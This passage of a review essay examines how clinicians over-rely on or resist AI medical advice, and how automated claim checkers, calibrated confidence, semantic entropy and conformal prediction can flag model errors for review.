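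Clinicians might accept wrong advice from a colleague as readily as from an AI. That would not make the wrong treatment any less harmful to the patient, but it matters for deciding how to prevent such errors. If clinicians give too much weight to any confident advice, warning them about the particular faults of AI will do little, and asking them to commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the advice may do more.

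### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both reliance rates with a system that shows its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone. They then saw the system's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, marked whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitation had not mentioned that some of the system's answers would be wrong. The answers came from Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model well behind the best current ones.

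Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The adoption rate was 64.3% and the resistance rate was 64.6%. The physicians were not simply deferring to the AI, because that would have put their resistance rate near zero.

Their decisions did, however, depend heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the system's answer:

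| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice after a right first answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the system gave a wrong answer and nothing it cited seemed to support that answer, physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it. When a cited passage did seem to support the wrong answer, they gave up the right one in 15 of 23 cases.

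The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%, though even the top of that range is far below 92%. A bigger problem is that the researchers did not assign the support at random. The physicians judged it themselves, after seeing the system's answer. A physician who was only half sure of the right answer may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to switch. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, with or without a citation.

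Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a test in which the same answers appear with citations that support them, citations that only match their topic, citations that contradict them, or no citations. They also cite earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in an answer. This makes it more likely that citations lower resistance, but the participants were not experts, and trusting an answer is not the same as changing a decision. Written explanations may have a similar effect. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented to them, although the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

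The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On questions that three of them had rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of the raters saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The table covers decisions in which only the physician or only the system was right at first. In the 144 of these where the citations appeared to support the system's answer, the system was right 121 times, so a physician who always accepted its answer would have been right 84% of the time.

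The same habit that corrected most of the physicians' mistakes also led them to make new ones. They could have avoided the new mistakes only by distinguishing sources that supported an answer from sources that only seemed to. The apixaban label, for example, seems to support 5 mg to a reader who stops at the usual dose, although Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer.

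### Which errors clinicians notice

In most of these experiments, the main conclusion of the advice was wrong. Sometimes only a detail is wrong, and clinicians may be even less likely to notice that. Ashoo describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters using medical information from GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none.

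The clinicians also did no better at catching errors when the stakes were higher. This is perhaps the most worrying finding, because a sensible way to save time is to check quickly when little depends on the answer and carefully when a lot does. Either these clinicians did not adjust their checking this way, or adjusting it did not help them catch more errors.

The 15.8% detection rate does not show how many of the missed hallucinations would have harmed someone, since some invented details make no difference to treatment. The rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a clinician who rejected every statement would catch every hallucination but also reject every correct statement. Ashoo notes that the result does not necessarily apply to experienced doctors.

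*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in a children's emergency department, where a language model drafted discharge documents for real patients and clinicians reviewed the drafts before signing. The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

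The clinicians had just treated these children and could compare an invented symptom or test with what they remembered, which may explain the difference. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss because it can still read naturally. MS, for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. A clinician who asks a model about an unfamiliar disease has no memory to compare the answer with, so clinicians would probably be less successful at catching errors in treatment advice than they were at catching invented statements.

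The trial involved a single hospital and 58 AI drafts, and reviewers judged none of the errors left in the final medical records to be seriously consequential. It still gives a reason to distrust edit counts, a common measure of oversight, because they don't measure the errors that nobody noticed. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but most of the wrong expansions survived.

Omissions, like the missing weight criterion in the apixaban answer, are even harder to notice. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. The AI had missed cancers in some of the sets. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the AI.

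The study compared these results with those of the same readers working unaided, so the drop measures harm and not just the absence of help. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. But readers probably did worse because they treated a missing prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find, and that explanation applies well beyond mammography. A clinician who reads a language model's list of possible diagnoses could easily assume that a disease missing from the list can be ruled out.

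### How far experience helps

The standard experiment on the effect of clinicians' experience predates most clinical use of language models. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a rating for each mammogram that supposedly came from an AI system. These ratings were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists time to develop some trust in the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

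| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. When the AI's suggestions were right (middle column), all three groups did about equally well, so a department whose AI is rarely wrong could go a long time without finding out which of its doctors can catch an error.

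The figures do not estimate performance in real screening, because there was no actual AI system and the readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez notes that the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. This could bias the result in either direction. Frequent errors may make clinicians more alert, in which case they would catch an even smaller share when errors are rare, but a long record of good advice would also make their trust more reasonable. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not compare these results with how the radiologists performed without AI, so some errors may have been missed because the mammograms were difficult.

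Other studies found similar results. In the chest X-ray experiment, 42% of the internal and emergency physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians were never misled. Each participant saw only two cases with wrong advice, so one lucky or unlucky answer could move someone from one group to another. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents that used written descriptions of breast cases and risk estimates from a language model. The odds of automation bias among the more advanced residents were less than a tenth of those among the others, but with so few participants the size of that difference is very uncertain.

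Experience helps clinicians catch errors when it is with the task at hand. A senior emergency physician may be close to a novice on a rare skin disease. A large share of the questions that clinicians put to OpenEvidence fall outside their own field, so seniority will protect patients less than one might expect from the mammography results.

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skill that clinicians need for checking it. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they performed without AI. A change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop, and no one has yet shown that it lasts.

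### Average benefit and caught errors

Clinicians would not necessarily do better without AI. In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were similar with the model (76%) and without it (74%), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues later tested decisions about patient care, and *AI Consilium* reports that physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

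In a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a collaborative system in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then synthesized the two assessments. *AI Consilium* reports that clinicians did better with the system than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone.

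The dermatology study shows how that can happen. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published make it possible to work out who was right in all 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | System's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **All decisions** | | **736** | **608** |

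The system was right in 644 decisions (87.5%). The physicians, after considering its answers and reading its citations, were right in 608 (82.6%). They rejected wrong advice and answered correctly in 31 decisions, but they rejected correct advice in 61, and in another six they abandoned a correct answer that the system had also given. If they had accepted every answer unchecked, their accuracy would have been almost five percentage points higher, but they would have caught none of the system's errors.

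That is how average benefit and error-catching can move in opposite directions. Leaving aside the odd cases in which a physician abandons a right answer that the system agrees with, the change in accuracy from using a model is

change in accuracy = (adoption rate × W) − ((1 − resistance rate) × R)

where W is the share of cases in which the clinician is wrong and the model right, and R is the share in which the clinician is right and the model wrong. In the dermatology study, W was 23.2% and R was 6.5%, so adoption counted for much more than resistance. As models improve, R shrinks further. The average can then keep rising even if clinicians stop resisting wrong advice altogether, and a hospital that measured only the average would see nothing but progress.

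An average of this kind gives a wrong answer about a harmless rash the same weight as a wrong answer about a melanoma, since each is one decision out of 736. If the few errors that clinicians fail to catch are the dangerous ones, the average could rise even as serious harm increases. To find out, researchers would have to report how often clinicians resist wrong advice separately from overall accuracy, and weight errors by the harm they could do.

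The two reliance rates leave out the 44 decisions in which both the physician and the system were wrong. These decisions deserve more attention than they have had, because they come closest to the situation of a clinician who consults a model because she does not know the answer. In 23 of them, the physician judged that at least one citation supported the system's wrong answer. The physicians had only the system's own citations to go on, and they corrected none of these mistakes. They might have corrected some with a guideline open beside them, but they were not supposed to consult textbooks or colleagues.

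## Software that checks claims against sources and patient records

A program can search a whole drug label or hospital record in seconds, which a busy clinician cannot do for every answer. Developers have used this speed to build checkers that compare what a language model generates with the documents it should rest on. The usual method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. For each claim, retrieve the passages in the source, or the entries in the patient's record, that are most likely to bear on it.
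3. Have a language model label the claim supported, contradicted or not addressed by what the search found.
4. Show the clinician every claim that did not come out as supported.

A summary of a hospital stay might contain 30 claims, and the clinician would then need to look closely at only two or three. Identifying the right ones depends on all four steps.

### From answer to flag

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change its meaning. For example, an answer might give the usual apixaban dose as 5 mg twice a day unless the patient meets two of the criteria for a lower one. A careless split produces the claim "The dose is 5 mg twice a day", which drops the condition. Splitting can also produce claims that the answer never made. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, and reported no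 sign of heart disease or of an infection around the eyes. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had found no eye infection, which that test cannot detect. Keeping sentences whole avoids this problem, but a sentence that contains both a true claim and a false one then gets a single label. The quality of the split also depends on the model. When models split clinical notes into facts in *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), Gemini's facts were highly relevant and correct, while Llama-3 generated fewer facts and did so inconsistently.

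Retrieval determines what evidence the labelling model gets. In VeriFact, the number of retrieved facts mattered more than any other setting. In one of the best configurations, agreement with clinicians on single claims rose from 70.9% with five facts from the record to 88.8% with fifty. It fell to 83.6% when the search covered only the current admission. That restriction could exclude a fact that determines a patient's dose, such as a weight recorded only in an old nursing note.

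The labelling model then needs a rule for what counts as support. Liu and colleagues, who planted diagnoses in hospital records, also used a checker of this kind. They told it to ignore outside medical knowledge, so it labelled a plausible claim "not addressed" if the reference did not mention it. They treated certainty as part of the claim, so an answer counted as contradicting the reference if it presented a possible pneumonia as definite or hedged about a confirmed diagnosis. VeriFact puts partly supported claims in the same category as contradicted ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave partial support its own label, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

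Labels can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In one VeriFact example, the claim was that a patient had become confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The search found seven facts. One confirmed that he had taken the Ambien, and two listed an infection as the cause of the confusion. The model labelled the claim "not supported" when the facts were sorted by relevance but "supported" when they were sorted by date, although none of them named Ambien as the cause. Across the whole test, the format of the list changed agreement by only a few percentage points, so a good average can hide reversals like this one.

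A flag helps only if the clinician looks into it and reaches the right conclusion. Clinicians may also trust a claim too much because it has no flag. The breast-screening readers made this mistake, missing more cancers when the AI gave no prompt.

### VeriFact and the clinicians

VeriFact's test is unusually large, covering 13,290 statements about 100 patients from MIMIC-III. The team had Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, summarise each hospital stay from the notes, and also used the summaries that the patients' own doctors had written. They split both kinds of summary into statements, some of them whole sentences and some single claims. Three clinicians compared each statement with the record, and the majority label became the reference. When all three disagreed, further physicians decided the label.

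The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on this, and each took an average of nearly two and a half minutes per statement. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check the 28 claims in a typical model-written summary. *Artificial Authority* describes another evaluation of summaries, in which a model took 22 seconds per summary and physicians took about ten minutes.

| Statements | VeriFact's best agreement with the majority label | Agreement between clinicians |
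|---|---|---|
| Model-written summary, single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Model-written summary, sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Doctor-written summary, single claims | about 65% | 73.3% |
| Doctor-written summary, sentences | about 67% | 66.6% |

Chung and colleagues suggest in their abstract that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, contrasting its 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5%. But the first figure is for sentences and the second is for single claims, on which the two are practically equal. The study also compares VeriFact with the clinicians' majority vote, but compares the clinicians with each other. A majority vote cancels out some individual errors, so almost any competent checker will agree with it more often than two individuals agree with each other. It would be fairer to compare each clinician with the majority of the others. The results support the more modest conclusion in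 the body of the paper, that VeriFact does about as well as an individual clinician, and only on model-written summaries.

Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well the clinicians agreed on errors, because most claims in the model-written summaries were supported. Among claims that at least one clinician had labelled not supported, the kind a checker is meant to find, agreement fell to 34%. If that figure averages over pairs of clinicians, it is close to the 33% that a two-to-one split would give, so the three rarely all rejected the same claim.

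VeriFact did worse on the doctors' summaries because the doctors knew things that were not in the available notes, from other wards or from talking to the patient. The checker may therefore flag a doctor's correction to an AI draft when the correction is based on something the patient has just told her. Merging the two negative labels raised VeriFact's agreement to about 79%.

The final study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the accompanying data as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. The data include labels from nine models, some of which reason before answering. All nine are open-weight models that hospitals can run themselves, but they are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

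### Other checkers and other experts

Early checkers did badly. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 look for hallucinations in answers to health questions. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.56, about the same as laypeople (0.57) and well below medical experts (0.70). Part of the gap with the experts arose because they consulted reference works, while GPT-4 had to rely on its own knowledge.

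Recent results are better but uneven. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model that graded answers to patients' questions about surgery agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) warn that most such evidence comes from English text and pooled figures. One of those figures, 93.2%, appears to be VeriFact's final result. They tested six open-weight models on documents from a German university hospital, where data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside companies.

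In one task, models looked for errors in letters explaining a tumour board's conclusions to patients. They caught between 13% and 90% of the clinical errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The combination that caught 90% agreed least with the experts overall, probably because it raised many false alarms. A version of the same model that reasons before answering raised fewer false alarms, but with the same instructions it caught only 62% of the errors. Pakull and colleagues conclude that these models cannot safely replace experts in evaluating German clinical text.

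Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, built a checker that looks for types of fault instead of going claim by claim. It was part of a red-teaming study, which deliberately tries to make models fail. GPT-4o coordinates seven specialised checkers, all running on OpenAI's o3, that look for false medical facts, bad citations, faulty logic, neglected or distorted context, unsafe advice, ignored instructions and any other inaccuracies.

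The researchers tested it on 260 cases, about half of them hallucinations. It caught 83.2% of the hallucinations, and 79.8% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about one good answer in five. The test may have been easier than real use. The hallucinations came from questions known to cause errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the good answers came from a separate set of near-ideal responses, so differences in style might have helped the software tell them apart. When Claude models replaced OpenAI's, agreement with the physicians' labels was much lower, equivalent to about 68% accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50%.

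### Filters that act before anyone reads the answer

Some systems remove suspect claims automatically. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter in OpenManus, an agent system in which a language model plans its own steps and uses tools such as web search. OpenManus ran on Llama-4 and took the doctor's role in simulated consultations. It often treated unanswered questions as answered or made up test results. A second pass by Llama-4 was meant to remove these fabrications from the system's messages to the patient.

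The filter blocked between 73% and 85% of the hallucinations, depending on the version of the system and the set of cases. The paper's headline figure of 89.9% is higher because it is the drop from the hallucinations the original system generated to those that got through the filter in the final version. It also includes the effect of better instructions, which reduced hallucinations before the filter ran.

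Even in the final version, at least one hallucination got through in 36% of the cases based on exam questions. About 39% would be expected, because cases averaged 2.2 hallucinations and each had a one-in-five chance of getting through. The researchers defined every unblocked hallucination as having affected the diagnosis, but diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between cases with and without one. They suggest that an invented fact may sometimes have led the system to gather more information.

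### The arithmetic of flags

A checker's usefulness depends on its accuracy and on how often the model is wrong. If 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a checker that detects 80% of errors flags 32 of the 40. If it also flags 10% of the 960 correct answers, that adds 96 false flags. The clinician then gets 128 flags, 32 of them for wrong answers, and eight errors go unflagged.

In general, for an error rate p, a detection rate d and a false-flag rate f,

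share of flags that are real = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

The same checker gives very different results with better and worse models:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Errors without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
| 40 | 32 | 96 | 25% | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |

As models improve, then, clinicians spend more time on false flags. They may learn to dismiss the flags, and Pakull and colleagues note that false alarms erode clinicians' trust. Pan and colleagues' checker would do worse than the one in the example. With 40 errors in 1,000 answers, it would catch about 33 of them but wrongly flag around 200 good answers, so only one flag in seven would mark a real error.

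Still, the checker in the example would save a lot of work. At three minutes per answer, reviewing all 1,000 takes 50 hours, while reviewing only the 128 flagged ones takes about six and a half. The error rate among the 872 unflagged answers is 0.9%, compared with 4% among all 1,000.

These savings depend on clinicians recognising every real flag. If they accept 70% of them, they correct about 22 errors, and 18 of the original 40 remain. They may also reject some of the 96 correct answers that the checker flagged by mistake.

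These figures are for whole answers. A checker that labels individual claims needs a far lower false-flag rate. If it wrongly flags 10% of correct claims and its errors are independent, about 95% of fully correct 28-claim summaries will have at least one false flag. At a 1% rate, about a quarter still will.

An imperfect checker can nonetheless measure an error rate quite well, because the false flags can be subtracted:

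error rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (d − f)

In the example, this gives (0.128 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 4%, the correct rate. Pan and colleagues used this kind of correction to estimate how often different models hallucinated. It works for a large batch of answers if d and f are accurate for that batch, but a clinician cannot use it to determine whether a particular flag is correct.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

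A second model adds most when its errors are unrelated to the first model's. Suppose two models are each wrong on 4% of questions, and a program flags every question on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04 × 0.04 of the questions, or fewer than two in 1,000. Nearly all of the first model's 40 errors then get a flag. If the errors are correlated, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

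p² + r × p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, both models are wrong on about 21 questions in 1,000. If they also give the same wrong answer each time, more than half of the first model's errors get no flag, although the second model is just as accurate as before.

Different models can make the same errors because they learn from much of the same medical literature, including its mistakes, and often work from the same input. If the input omits the woman's weight, a checking model from another company will not have it either.

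In VeriFact's main experiments, a single Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and labelled each claim. Comparing a claim with retrieved text gives the model information that was not in its training, so this check is less circular than asking the model whether its summary was right. But a model that misread a note when summarising it may misread the same note when checking.

Checkers may also favour text that resembles their own. Pakull and colleagues had their six models compare pairs of discharge summaries, one by a doctor and one by a language model, and then compare them again in reverse order. When the models changed their choice, all six switched to the model-written summary more often than to the doctor's. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* reports no such preference in a model that graded diagnoses. But that test covered only 37 patients,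 too few to rule out a modest bias, and short diagnoses have little style for a checker to favour.

Some systems combine several checkers by vote. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of language models can reliably replicate expert judgment in fact-checking. If three checkers each miss 20% of errors, a majority vote would miss 10.4% if their misses are independent, but still 20%, at three times the cost, if they all miss the same errors. Using models from different companies may make their errors less similar, but a different checker can also be worse, as the poor result with Claude in Pan and colleagues' test suggests.

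A program that follows fixed rules is less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes one that converts each claim into an item, an attribute, a value and a time, then checks numbers, dates and logic against the record. Fluent wording would not lead it to accept 68 kg when the record lists 58 kg. However, its rules cover rare and specialised areas poorly, and it fails if it converts a claim incorrectly.

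### Supported by the record, wrong for the patient

A checker can miss the error in the apixaban answer because the answer makes no claim about the woman's weight. Her weight is in her record, but the checker never searches for it, so every claim passes even though the dose is wrong. A clinician who goes through the answer line by line can miss the error for the same reason.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact cannot detect omissions. A model can grade an answer for completeness, but apparently less reliably than for accuracy. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a model's grades for answers to eye-care questions with those of a senior ophthalmologist, measuring agreement with kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.79 for accuracy and 0.44 for completeness. A trainee agreed with the senior ophthalmologist on completeness somewhat better than the model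 did, with a kappa of 0.57.

Recommendations are also harder for these checkers to handle than factual statements such as "She weighs 58 kg," because an instruction such as "Give her 5 mg" asserts nothing that the record could confirm. For this reason, VeriFact's researchers classed such instructions in doctors' notes as invalid for checking. A checker can still test the facts behind an instruction, or whether a guideline gives the same advice, but someone then has to decide whether those facts justify the instruction for this patient. A checker might even treat an old prescription for 5 mg in the record as support for the new one.

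The patient record may also be wrong. VeriFact treats everything in it as true, including old errors that a later note has corrected and text copied forward from earlier visits. Such a checker would accept an out-of-date weight. Its check can also become circular if the record contains AI-written notes.

A checker could catch the apixaban error by looking up the facts that determine the drug's dose, whether or not the answer mentions them, and flagging any that are missing or out of date. Someone would have to write and maintain a list of these facts for every drug. Such lists are feasible for common prescriptions with clear criteria, but much harder to write for open-ended diagnostic questions.

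## Using a model's uncertainty to decide what to check

Clinicians don't have time to check every answer fully, so it would help to know which answers most need checking. Suppose a doctor gets 20 answers from a model in a day, two of them wrong, and has time to check five. If she picks five at random, she will catch one error every two days on average. If a signal ranked both wrong answers among the five most doubtful each day, she could catch both with the same effort.

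Claim-by-claim checkers get a signal of what to check by comparing an answer with documents. Other methods get it from the model, using its stated confidence, the probabilities it calculates, or how much its answers vary across repeats of the same question.

### Calibration and stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The number can be taken at face value if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level:

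P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To calculate it, they sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

A clinician choosing which answers to check needs a model with good discrimination, which Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define as how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the clinician choose between answers. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a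 randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Stated confidence, which is itself generated text, has been poor at distinguishing a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Typical ratings were between 90 and 100, and their AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. The researchers also measured confidence using the probability each model assigned to the letter of its chosen option, which gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87.

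GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models, was right 89% of the time. The published rates imply that, out of 1,000 answers, about 283 would fall below the best cut-off for token probability, including 96 of the 110 wrong ones. A clinician who checked only those 283 could catch 87% of the errors. The 717 unchecked answers would still contain 14 errors. The method would probably do somewhat worse on new questions, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions they tested it on. It also suits multiple-choice exams unusually well, because the whole answer is a single letter.

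Newer models' stated confidence can be more accurate. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 80.9% and a calibration error of 0.04. GPT-4o answered 78.4% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 90.9%. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, answered half correctly, with an average stated confidence of almost 99%. The researchers could not compare GPT-5's stated confidence with its token probabilities, because OpenAI's interface did not supply them.

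Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to harder ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in mathematics. Its stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of them. Research mathematics is far from medicine, but clinicians also tend to want help with hard questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 general questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

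### Semantic entropy

Software can also put the same question to a model several times and see whether the answers agree. The answers can differ because the software picks each token partly at random. Differences in wording are harmless, but differences in meaning suggest that the answer depends on chance. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a way to measure only the differences in meaning:

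1. Generate several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Find the share p of the answers in each group, and calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

"Apixaban 5 mg twice a day" and "10 mg of apixaban a day in two equal doses" imply each other, so they belong in one group. A language model usually judges whether answers match in this way. The full method also weights the answers by their token probabilities, but counting the answers in each group works about as well, so the method can be used with any chatbot, even one that doesn't report those probabilities.

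Suppose that a model answers the question about the 82-year-old woman's apixaban ten times. Five answers recommend 5 mg, three recommend 2.5 mg and two recommend a different drug. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of 2.30 nats. If all ten recommend 5 mg, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 = 0.

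If the model recommends 5 mg every time, the entropy is zero whether or not that dose is right, because the formula doesn't include the drug label or any facts about the patient. The model may well do this when the input leaves out the woman's weight, and a wrong dose would then score as low as a correct one.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. Their example is a model that sometimes gives the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. They state that the method does not help with systematic errors, such as those a model learned from mistakes in its training data. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that also counted differences in wording.

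### Medical tests of semantic entropy

In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o with 1,670 questions adapted from the UK membership exams in obstetrics and gynaecology. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.97 on 105 questions for which specialists judged the answers. The software grouped the answers entirely correctly for only 30% of questions, but the scores were still informative.

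The study's preprint, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), reports that for questions on which all ten answers fell into one group, specialists judged 90.5% of those answers correct, which works out at 19 of 21. But when they judged the lowest-perplexity answers to the same questions, only 57.1% were correct. The two figures should match if all ten answers meant the same thing, so the software had probably grouped together some answers that differed. Apparent agreement can therefore be partly due to grouping errors.

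*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of withholding high-entropy answers, using 706 questions about medical images and generating 15 answers to each. GPT-4o's accuracy was 51.7% on all the questions and 76.3% on the 334 that passed the stricter of two entropy limits. That limit was about 0.69 nats, which would rule out an answer with the 5-3-2 split above. By these figures, the system withheld about 110 correct answers and let about 79 wrong ones through.

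Much of the improvement came from withholding answers to the harder kinds of question. GPT-4o's answers passed the limit on 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan, but on only 11 of 125 about abnormalities, which arguably matter most to a patient. For GPT-4.1, consistency was not a sign of accuracy on the abnormality questions. Its answers passed on 31 of them, but only three of those 31 (9.7%) were right, compared with 12.8% on all 125.

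Repeated errors may also make up a growing share of errors as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated 15 more answers to each trivia or science question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones. Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.36 to 0.54, which is near or below chance.

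A second model can expose some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is encouraging for errors that come from a particular model's training, but not for those caused by missing input.

The reliability of uncertainty scores also varies between specialties. Testoni and Calixto tested ten open-weight models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties, and semantic entropy performed best overall among the scoring methods they compared. But its calibration and discrimination changed with the specialty and the type of question. In paediatrics, the most accurate model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, was right about 89% of the time but less well calibrated than Llama 3.1 70B, which was right about 85% of the time. An entropy limit chosen for cardiology questions might therefore work badly in another specialty.

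### Conformal prediction

Semantic entropy has no built-in rule for how much disagreement is too much. Conformal prediction sets a threshold using past cases with known answers, then gives the clinician a set of possible answers instead of a single answer.

Suppose that a hospital has 99 past dosing questions with known correct answers, and a model that assigns a probability to each option. For each question, the software calculates

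score = 1 − probability assigned to the correct option

The software sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold. If that score is 0.85, the software will keep every option with a probability of at least 0.15 for each new question. For a new patient, the model might assign 70% to apixaban 5 mg, 22% to apixaban 2.5 mg and 8% to another drug. The set contains both apixaban doses, and the clinician has to find out what determines the right dose.

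This procedure comes with a guarantee:

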